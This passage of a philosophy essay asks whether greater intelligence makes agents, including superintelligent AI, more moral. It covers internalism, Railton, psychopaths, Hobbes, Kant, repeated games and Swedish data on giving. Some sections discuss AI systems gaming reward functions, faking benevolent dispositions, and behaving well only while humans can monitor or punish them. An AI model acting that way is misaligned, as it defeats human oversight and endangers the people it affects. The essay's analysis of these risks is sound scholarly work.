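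The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them accept both views. The figure would be 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower than that.

### From true beliefs to good conduct

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on an internet forum, defends a version of the argument that depends on tendencies:

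1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Greater intelligence tends to give agents more true beliefs.
3. So it tends to give them more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that an act is wrong is a very good reason not to do it, and a motive too.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit the moral truth, and will probably be moral.

The post concedes that an agent devoted to paperclips could exist. It rejects only Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts almost no constraint on an agent's goals.

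History seems to offer some support. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. But many of them were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they did not need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with the regime. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned for the Nazis.

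The argument has a more general weakness. Even if intelligence promotes true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs promote good conduct, intelligent agents may not behave better overall. Suppose a bank employs 100 slow clerks and 100 quick ones, and some of them cheat on their expenses:

| | Know it is wrong | Of these, cheat | Don't know | Of these, cheat | Total who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
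| Slow clerks | 50 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Quick clerks | 80 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Quick clerks are more likely to know that cheating is wrong, and in both groups the clerks who know this cheat less often. But quick clerks are also better at hiding their cheating, which tempts more of them, so they cheat more overall. Readers of the post made the related objection that several weak tendencies do not add up to "probably". One added that a machine might become able to overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough to be sure of finding the moral truth.

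The fourth step is the most doubtful. The post defends it in two ways. The first is that judging an act to be wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason not to aim at it. This would help only if greater intelligence made agents ideally rational in the required sense. The second is that the judgement gives any sufficiently rational agent some motivation, which other motives could outweigh. That is easier to believe, but, as the post admits, it does not guarantee that even a perfectly rational agent would be moral.

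Another reader distinguished between believing that an act is wrong according to some privileged system of rules, believing that it *is* wrong, and deciding not to do it. A guest in a monastery may know that the rules forbid talking at supper but see nothing wrong with it. Even if he does believe it is wrong, he may still talk.

### What an internalist says about amoralists

In the main reply, Dung grants the argument a strong form of internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. On this view, it seems that a superintelligent machine that knew what it ought to do would have to want to do it.

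The usual objection to strong internalism is that amoralists seem possible. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on our duties to the poor and give her students wise advice about their lives. She might say "I ought to give more" when appropriate, yet feel no inclination to give anything.

Strong internalists can agree that such a professor could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to give. Some, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, say she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what people call a duty". Others say she has never fully mastered moral words, even though she uses them correctly.

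Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction that intelligent people will be moved by what they say. Similarly, most of us would say that an apology is sincere only if the person making it feels some regret. A clever thief may know this and still feel none, in which case he is insincere when he tells the court he is sorry.

Dung applies the point to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism implies only that the machine did not mean what it said. "This is not comforting," Dung writes, and the machine's insincerity makes no difference to the people it killed.

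The original argument is still valid, since a machine that knew it ought to spare people would be motivated to spare them. But Dung's reply makes the second condition much harder to accept. If nobody can have moral knowledge without moral motivation, we can't assume that a machine will have moral knowledge just because it is intelligent. We would first have to show that its intelligence would give it that motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

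A defender might answer that a machine ignorant of moral truths would fail to understand part of reality, and so would not be superintelligent. But the machine could predict which acts people would condemn, apply any moral principle to new cases, and find inconsistencies that philosophers had overlooked. If it lacked only the motive to act morally, calling that lack ignorance would not make the machine more likely to gain the motive by thinking further.

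Someone could still hold that fully understanding another person's suffering *causes* concern for that person. This may be true of many people, but it is a claim about how minds work, so it must be supported by evidence rather than by the meaning of "ought".

### Internalism with conditions

Ordinary people are a problem for strong internalism too. A man with severe depression may judge that he ought to answer his friends' letters and yet feel no motivation to answer them. It seems harsh to say that he doesn't really think he ought to. Many philosophers therefore prefer conditional internalism, which holds that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates a person, or gives her a reason, if she meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly cites Michael Smith's version, which holds that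 someone who judges an act to be wrong is either motivated not to do it or practically irrational.

These views describe the depressed man better, but they weaken the case for expecting an intelligent machine to be good. Such a machine may not be psychologically normal, at least by human standards. If practical rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, a paperclip-maker could be fully rational, and a conditional internalist would have to say, as the strong internalist does, that its moral judgements were insincere. If practical rationality includes being moved by moral reasons, the paperclip-maker is irrational, but its skill gives no reason to think that greater intelligence would make it less irrational.

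*On Rational Amoralists* similarly argues that calling amoral people irrational is either factually false or relies on a questionable idea of irrationality. The second possibility seems like less of a problem for me than for a philosopher who wants the charge to be one that amoralists must accept.

Many internalists also allow other motives to outweigh the moral one. A machine built to make paperclips, with a weak desire to spare people, would spare them if it could still make just as many paperclips. But it could make more by using the iron in our bodies and building factories on the land our farms and cities occupy, so its desire for paperclips could outweigh its desire to spare us.

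### Railton on learning from other people

Peter Railton's case for expecting intelligence and morality to go together is based on how an agent becomes intelligent, not on what counts as a moral judgement. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness, may have a common origin. If so, engineers could perhaps build a highly intelligent machine with no moral sensitivity, but doing so without damaging the rest of its intelligence would be hard.

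Railton's main evidence comes from infants. A baby has to rely on her eyes and memory before she has any proof that they are reliable, because she needs them to get that proof. She has to trust other people similarly. If she refused to trust anyone until she knew who deserved it, she would miss the experiences that could teach her. By nine months, infants can infer what someone is trying to do from their behavior. In their second year, they help strangers who are struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

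Human two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone. But they readily work together and share what they gain, which even adult chimpanzees do not do in the same way. Railton thinks this cooperation explains much of the later difference in intelligence, since people learn language and most of what they know from one another.

Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Usually 60% to 70% of students say you should not beckon. In another, you wave the five workers out of the way, but a bystander follows the same signal, steps onto the track and dies. In this case, 70% to 90% say you should wave. Most students would also trust a roommate less if they learned the roommate would beckon,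 but not if the roommate would wave. Railton infers that people make moral judgements partly by asking what sort of person would act that way, using the same understanding of others that helps them predict behaviour.

Railton calls these polls only suggestive. They give some reason to think general intelligence helps people recognise and judge moral features, but they don't show that it makes people care. The evidence about infants is more relevant to motivation, because toddlers help. But it doesn't show that they learn well because they want to help, since evolution could have given human children both traits.

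Railton recognises that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. He answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much sooner if they pooled their data than if each used its own to get ahead of the others.

Railton's point holds for communities, since a town in which everyone lied would learn very little. But one liar in an honest town can learn as much as his neighbours, just as a man can use a public library without having written any of its books. Railton's account may explain why high intelligence first arose among cooperative animals, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation from an agent that can learn from what humans have already written.

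### Training a machine for any reward

Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But if intelligent agents with bad goals were very hard to produce, there would be less reason to fear them.

Dung first replies that a machine could understand morality perfectly without wanting to act on it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, who means the ability to respond appropriately to ethical features as well as to detect them. He suggests, for example, that a machine could give weight to other people's goals for their own sake when it chooses what to do. Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's hypothesis is at least a proposal of this kind.

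Dung's better reply concerns reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. The designers choose the scoring rule, called the reward function. Dung argues that a system can learn to excel at almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points endlessly by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal.

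Railton could accept all this, because a system doesn't need to understand anyone to steer in circles. His hypothesis concerns general intelligence, which has to cope with other people and with problems nobody foresaw. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks under an equally wide range of rewards. If it couldn't, its abilities would limit the goals it could have. He is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems trained in other ways, because it is harder to say what final goals they have, if any.

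People often think about their final goals and change them, which is a problem for Dung's view. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and few parents would accept that they love their children only as a means to something more basic. More plausibly, he also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals separately from its reasoning, while in people the two may be connected. Intelligence and final goals could then be independent in machines but not in people.

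### Psychopaths

Psychopaths look like a natural test of whether knowing what is right and wanting to do it are connected in people. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine notes that they are often given as examples of rational amoralists. According to Wonderly, psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 traits, each scored from 0 to 2. A diagnosis requires a total of at least 30, and the average person scores about 4. Many psychopaths reason well enough to manipulate other people skilfully.

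Shaun Nichols argues that psychopaths lack feeling. Part of his evidence comes from a test of whether people can distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Most four-year-olds recognise that hitting is more serious, and that it would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. Psychopaths have done badly on this test. Nichols thinks poor reasoning can't explain this, because young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities do well. In his view, ordinary moral judgement depends on rules against actions that already upset us, and psychopaths don't get upset in the normal way.

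Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett answer that psychopaths also reason badly about what to do. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reason is impaired, so rationalists, who think morality is part of practical reason, can explain their moral failings as well as Nichols can. In Wonderly's summary of the impairments Maibom has in mind, psychopaths act on impulse, overestimate their abilities and find it hard to change course when something stops working. They may therefore struggle to follow a plan, or to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Kennett (2006) also concludes in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that rationalism is compatible with the evidence.

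Kennett mentions a psychopath who wanted to buy beer on his way to a party but had left his wallet at home. Instead of going home for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. This was stupid as well as cruel, since he risked years in prison to avoid walking back.

But stupidity doesn't explain the cruelty. A kind man who was just as impulsive might have spent his rent money on the beer or turned up at the party with nothing, but he would not have clubbed the attendant. Wonderly asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much more severe than their rational ones, and Nichols can answer this more easily than Maibom or Kennett can.

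The evidence for Nichols's view is also weaker than it appears. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points out that psychopaths tend to do well on a modified version of the test about moral rules and conventions. In a brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues told psychopaths to feel with a person whose hand was being slapped, and found that areas associated with empathy responded much more normally than without that instruction. Some psychopaths may therefore be able to empathise but seldom do so unprompted.

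In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) thinks rationalists should accept that psychopaths' problem lies mainly in their feelings, and should argue that people need feelings to respond to reasons. This makes rationalism easier to defend, but it doesn't support the hope that intelligence alone makes agents moral, because on this view an agent could be extremely good at getting what it wanted and still lack a feeling it needed to respond to moral reasons.

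Philosophers also disagree about whether psychopaths make moral judgements at all. Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that they do not, partly because psychopaths misuse moral words. Adina Roskies replies that psychopaths still know what is right and wrong, even if their moral concepts are impaired. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* is closer to Kennett's view, at least on murder and serious assault, where it says that psychopaths lack something central to moral understanding.

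Part of the disagreement is about words. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, observes that calling psychopaths insensitive to moral reasons is ambiguous. They might not believe that another person's pain is a reason to stop, or they might believe it and not care. To find out which, researchers would need a test of moral judgement that did not assume sincere judgements motivate people, and Wonderly describes how hard it has been to agree on one.

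Roskies may offer a better example of an amoralist. She describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They still had normal moral beliefs, she says, but were no longer inclined to act on them. If she is right, strong internalism is false, because these patients sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. An internalist could reply that they are only repeating what they used to believe. That reply would be more convincing if the patients could not apply their old beliefs to new cases.

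Psychopaths are some evidence for Railton's view, since their recklessness and indifference to others seem to go together. But one may not cause the other. Jesse Prinz suggests that psychopaths feel too little fear and sadness to develop guilt, and Maibom replies that the same lack would make it harder for them to learn from punishment, which is a failure of reason. Both could be right. A child learns through fear not to touch the stove again, and fear may also help him learn not to hit his sister. A child who felt little fear might grow up both reckless and callous. But a chess program learns from its defeats without fearing them, so a machine might learn to plan ahead without acquiring anything like a conscience.

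## Does intelligent self-interest lead to the same conduct as altruism?

An agent without a conscience may still behave well if it expects to lose by behaving badly. A shopkeeper who does not care about his customers can give them the right change because he wants them to come back. Intelligence helps people foresee these consequences, so a clever egoist might treat others much as an altruist would.

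### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning its setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims that both would steal from the market and kill anyone they wanted to. In the view he presents, people accept justice only as a compromise. Each person would most like to wrong others without punishment and most fears being wronged without being able to take revenge, so people agree on laws that rule out both.

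Glaucon is too pessimistic about the just man. In Batson's experiments, people who felt empathy for someone in need helped even when they believed nobody would know. But Glaucon's story is convincing about anyone who really is selfish. The ring removes the risks that had kept Gyges honest, without changing what he wants.

Cleverness can give a person some of the benefit of such a ring. Glaucon compares the perfectly unjust man to a skilful ship's pilot or doctor, who knows the limits of his powers, stays within them and can recover from a mistake. Intelligence helps such a man foresee punishment, which gives him a reason to behave well, but it also helps him escape punishment, which weakens that reason.

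### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes thought that even a clever man should not expect to get away with breaking an agreement. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he answers a character called the Foole, who believes in neither God nor justice. The Foole admits that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why breaking one would be unreasonable if he gained by it, especially if he gained so much power that nobody could punish him.

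Hobbes replies that we must judge a choice by what the person could foresee. A man who bets his house on a horse has acted foolishly even if the horse wins. Hobbes adds that people without a government to protect them need allies to stay alive, and no group would knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. Such a man survives only while others misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that. Even a successful rebel teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

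Hobbes is right about luck, but people can often count on the mistakes of others. Suppose a bookkeeper could take £10,000 from her firm, and discovery would cost her £300,000 in lost earnings. If she cares only about money, stealing is a good bet whenever the chance of discovery is below one in thirty. She should therefore leave the money alone if she is careless and has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, but take it if she is clever enough to reduce that chance to one in a hundred.

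Hobbes's reply works best for someone like a hunter whose band would drive him out to starve. It is weaker for a person who could move to another city and find new work.

### Kant's nation of devils

Kant thought good institutions could make selfish people behave well. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he considers the objection that a republic would need a nation of angels. He answers that the problem of organising a state has a solution "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent".

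Each devil wants laws to protect him and secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The constitution has to set these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such wishes. For example, a devil who collects taxes will take bribes if he can. But if the law rewards any devil who exposes a corrupt collector, the collector has to fear everyone who might want the reward. Kant says that such a system can force a man to be a good citizen even if he is not a morally good person.

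Intelligence explains why the devils would accept these laws, since each can see that he is safer under laws that bind him too. But it doesn't give any of them a reason to obey when he could safely cheat, and Kant claims only that their public conduct would be good. The constitution also protects only those the devils have some reason to include. They might keep peace among themselves and live by robbing a weaker people next door.

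Kant hoped that self-interest would also lead states to keep the peace, because war is bad for trade. He admitted that he could not predict the future with certainty on this basis. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### Meeting again

Even without a constitution, two selfish people may cooperate if they expect to meet again. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects. Suppose instead that the two play repeatedly, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. The payoffs in each round are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other.

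Let *d* be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or the game might end. A point two rounds away is worth *d*<sup>2</sup>, and so on.

- Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*<sup>2</sup> + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*).
- Defecting from now on is worth 5 + *d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + …, which equals 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least one half. The defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. If the future matters enough, the later losses add up to more than the gain.

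| Value of the next round (*d*) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |

The threshold depends on how the partner reacts. If he answers each defection with just one of his own, a player who defects once gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. Cooperating then scores at least as well only if *d* is at least two thirds.

A partner who never stops cooperating is easy to exploit. A player who values her partner's points half as much as her own may keep cooperating even when he defects. A selfish partner can then defect without being punished, unless she thinks ahead and punishes him anyway. Two selfish players may therefore cooperate for years in situations where a selfish player and a kind one would not.

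Caring about the future does not guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both do best by defecting, however patient they are. They have to reach mutual cooperation and then sustain it, and experiments suggest that intelligence helps.

### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American entrance test. The result held up under several checks, but the scores are university averages, not the players' own. Universities with high averages also tend to have richer students, who may find it easier to risk losing a few dollars by cooperating with a stranger.

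Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel used the players' own scores on Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. Pairs with higher average scores were more likely to cooperate with each other, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick Raven's test and had them return two days later to play a game for money. High scorers and low scorers played in separate sessions, and the researchers did not tell them why. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. When it ended, each player moved to a new partner.

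Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. Proto and colleagues estimate that by the last five games 44% of the low scorers used a strategy of always defecting, compared with 4% of the high scorers.

The low scorers who always defected earned less money than they could have. Against the other players in their sessions, always defecting earned about 29 points a round, while cooperating with anyone who cooperated back would have earned about 36. Low scorers were also more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In another game, where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated about equally well.

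These results do not show that the high scorers were kinder. When the researchers asked players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers, where it rose.

The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a selfish player can either always defect or cooperate until her partner defects. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is the better bet if more than about 16% of her partners will do the same and the rest will always defect. With a 50% chance, she needs more than about 38%. So the high scorers acted as intelligent egoists would, mostly cooperating when it was a good bet and mostly defecting when it was riskier.

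Proto and colleagues also grouped other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often at first, but the difference was small by the end. In these games, intelligence had a more lasting effect on cooperation than agreeableness did. But all the players were university students, so even those with low intelligence scores may have been above the population average.

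Intelligent players can also use what they know against a partner. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher-scoring players had less trust in lower-scoring partners, perhaps because they sensibly feared mistakes. But in one version of a game where both players gain by coordinating and each prefers a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

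### When the last round is known

In the Warwick games, nobody knew which round would be the last. If two selfish players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither can threaten to punish a defection in the tenth, so both will defect then, whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they will defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one. They end with 10 points each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

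This reasoning requires each player to be sure that the other is selfish and will think in the same way. Even a small doubt can change the result. Suppose that one partner in ten cooperates until someone defects on him, and the others defect from the start. A selfish player has two main options:

| Strategy over ten rounds | With the loyal partner | With the others | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
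| Cooperate until the partner defects, but always defect in round ten | 32 | 9 | 11.3 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 10.4 |

A few loyal people can therefore give a selfish player a reason to cooperate for nine rounds, but not in the tenth and last, when someone who cared enough about her partner would still cooperate. In a one-shot game the only round is also the last, and *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports more defection among more intelligent players. Researchers can look for the same last-round defection in language models.

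### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people should cooperate even if they will never meet again. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most at each moment, with constrained maximisers. The reference article *David Gauthier* explains that constrained maximisers resolve to cooperate with everyone who is disposed to do the same.

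The constrained maximiser keeps an agreement if she expects the other person to keep it too. She is not an altruist, and she would like the 5 points she could get by cheating. She gains because people who can tell what she is like will cooperate with her, while they defect against anyone they expect to cheat.

A constrained maximiser's gain depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. In a hypothetical village, half the people are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Each plays the game once against a randomly chosen neighbour, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect. A straightforward maximiser sometimes fools a constrained one into cooperating, and when he fails, they both defect.

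| How often the cheat succeeds | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| 32% | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 1.80 |

If cheats are easy to spot, honesty serves self-interest. But if someone can hide his real disposition often enough, he does better by only seeming honest, like Glaucon's unjust man with his excellent reputation. Intelligence can help people detect cheats and help cheats hide, so a rise in everyone's intelligence need not favour either, though an agent much cleverer than its neighbours would have the advantage.

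Even a person who gained by having the disposition might have no reason to act on it. Once her partner has cooperated, she gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by keeping her word. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. This is doubtful. A shopkeeper might benefit from being disposed to burn down his own shop if gangsters demanded money, provided they knew this and stayed away. But if they came anyway, burning it down would be absurd. Sam, who took a pill that made him care about other people's points, doesn't have this problem, because he no longer wants to cheat.

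Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case may work only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population in which everyone chooses rationally. A newcomer to the village can take the number of constrained maximisers as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, each person has to guess what the others will choose, and that guess affects which disposition is better. If one villager in ten were a constrained maximiser, the constrained maximisers would do worse once cheats fooled them more than about 12% of the time, compared with 32% if they were half the village.

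### Machines that people cannot punish

These difficulties grow when one agent is far more capable than the rest. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead an AI system to treat people well:

- It might treat them well because doing so serves its other goals.
- It might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition.
- It might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

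Fox and Shulman conclude that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely unless people design the system for it and the right conditions hold.

Relying on the system's other goals is risky because people may lose their leverage over it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox argued that benevolence of this kind depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. We may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligent machine. In the repeated game, a selfish player with a *d* of 0.9 still defects if the other player cannot respond.

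The problem with Gauthier's argument also applies to a lasting disposition to be benevolent. The machine would gain by acquiring this disposition only if people had something to offer in return and could tell that the disposition was genuine, and it would not need the disposition if it could fake it convincingly.

A machine that valued human welfare for its own sake would not need anyone to watch it. But such a machine would be altruistic, so self-interest would not explain its good conduct. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will value human welfare in this way.

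Several machines of similar power might keep agreements with one another because each could punish the others for breaking them. But like Kant's devils, they could leave anyone weaker out of those agreements.

### Victims who cannot retaliate

Even an agent of ordinary intelligence can find others it can harm without risk to itself. The directors of a chemical company might deal honestly with their customers, employees and inspectors, and still bury drums of waste that will leak in 200 years. The people who will drink the water can't sue, complain or stop buying the company's products. Infants and farm animals are in much the same position.

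Other people sometimes protect such victims by giving selfish people a reason to treat them well. If enough customers refuse to buy eggs from caged hens, a farmer who doesn't care about hens may open the cages. But most of those customers gain nothing from the boycott and join it because they care about the hens, so the farmer's good conduct depends on their altruism.

### What good conduct reveals about motives

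Suppose two treasurers have each kept a charity's accounts honestly for ten years, one out of concern for the charity and the other because auditors check every payment. Their conduct doesn't help us tell which is which, because both motives lead to honest accounts when every payment is checked.

Glaucon insists that to compare the just man with the unjust one, we must imagine a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust until he dies. If people honoured him for his justice, we could not tell whether he wanted justice or the honours. Hobbes also separates conduct from character, holding that a man who avoids doing wrong only out of fear remains unrighteous, even though his actions are guiltless.

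To learn about the treasurers' motives, we would have to see what each did when cheating was safe. But a clever egoist may suspect a test. The bookkeeper who steals £10,000 only when the chance of discovery is below one in thirty will close an open safe and tell her employer about it if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he is watching. A less careful thief might take the money, so an employer who relied on tests like this would dismiss the careless thief and might well trust the careful one with the safe.

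## Are more intelligent people more altruistic?

In a study of more than a million Swedes, more intelligent people gave more on the whole. We would expect this if intelligence made people more altruistic, but it is much easier to count people's gifts than to find out why they gave.

### Swedish conscripts

Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the test scores of 1.2 million people with official records of their behavior years later. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, people who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an eco-friendly car.

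Nearly all of these people were men. Sweden required men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, and more than 90% of the men in each year group took the enlistment test, which covered logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. Elinder and Erixson used the scores of everyone who had enlisted between 1969 and 1997 and was still alive in 2016. Conscripts had a reason to try hard, because good scores led to more attractive postings. Scores on the logical and verbal parts predicted all three behaviours best.

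The percentages are relative increases, which can make a modest difference sound large. About 17% of the men gave to charity, so a 40% increase brings the figure to about 24%. The table below uses the increases in the working-paper version of the study, and the averages and correlations are rough calculations from those figures. A correlation of 0 means two things have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they rise together in an exact straight line.

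| Behaviour | Share of men | Increase per standard deviation | Approximate correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 7.1 points | 0.19 |
| Voted | 43% | 12.8 points | 0.26 |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 points | 0.05 |

The gap is wider at the extremes. Men with the highest of the nine possible scores were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. But the correlations are so small that a man's score is a poor predictor of whether he gave.

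About 3,000 women had also volunteered for military service, so they may not have been typical. Among them, intelligence one standard deviation higher was associated with a 22% higher likelihood of giving and a 16% higher likelihood of voting, but no clear difference in car ownership.

### Comparing twins

Clever boys may be more likely to grow up in families that give to charity and vote. To check, Elinder and Erixson compared the brothers within 5,890 pairs of male twins. If only the family mattered, a twin who scored higher than his brother would be no more likely to give.

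Within pairs of twins, a man who was one standard deviation more intelligent than his brother was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to have an eco-friendly car, though the result for cars was only just statistically significant. These comparisons also adjusted for a psychologist's rating of each man's personality at enlistment. The link with giving was more than a third weaker than in the simple comparison, and the link with voting was nearly two-thirds weaker, so things other than intelligence accounted for much of the original association.

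Comparing twins removes the effect of what they share, usually their parents, home, neighbourhood, school and at least half of the genes that vary between people. Differences between them can still affect the results. One twin might have had a serious illness at six, or an inspiring teacher at fifteen, that affected both his test score and his generosity. Fraternal twins also differ in many of their genes. Elinder and Erixson accept that they have not proved that intelligence causes prosocial behaviour.

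Money does not seem to explain the remaining link. The estimates hardly changed when Elinder and Erixson took account of the twins' income, education, marriages and children. Erixson told Uppsala University that education plays an important role, but that intelligence also had an influence of its own.

### What the records show about motive

Elinder and Erixson do not claim that giving, voting or owning an eco-friendly car is mainly prosocial. A man counted as a giver if he gave 200 kronor (about $20) once in four years. He might have done so because he cared about refugees or because he wanted to impress a colleague who was collecting for them. Tax relief was probably not the main reason for most gifts, because donors did not cluster at 2,000 kronor a year, where the relief began. The records also leave out small anonymous gifts and unpaid help, so a man who drove his elderly neighbour to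 hospital every week could have no prosocial behaviour on record.

The voting records come from the 2009 election to the European Parliament, in which 45.5% of Swedish voters took part. Elinder and Erixson point out that voting makes little sense for a purely selfish person, because it takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result. But people can vote out of habit or because they enjoy supporting their side. They can also vote for a party that promises to make them richer at other people's expense.

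Elinder and Erixson list several reasons why intelligence might promote prosocial behaviour. Intelligent people may understand other people's needs better, or they may reason their way to ethical conclusions, as Singer suggests. Either could make them more altruistic. But they may also give because they can easily earn the money back, or selfishly, to show off their success or win favours in return.

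Intelligence might also help people act on wishes they already have. Suppose two brothers want to vote for whoever will do most for the poor. One remembers the date and works out what the parties are offering, while the other finds the leaflets confusing and stays at home. The first would look more prosocial in the records, although both wanted the same thing. This matters less for the results on giving, since a Swedish donor only had to give the charity his identity number for the gift to appear in the tax records.

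A small survey provides more direct evidence about motive. In answers available to Elinder and Erixson, 581 of the men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who were one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. The relationship is weak, and intelligent men may also be quicker to see which answer looks good. The survey's terms did not allow the researchers to compare the men's answers with the gifts they had made.

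### Questionnaires and laboratory games

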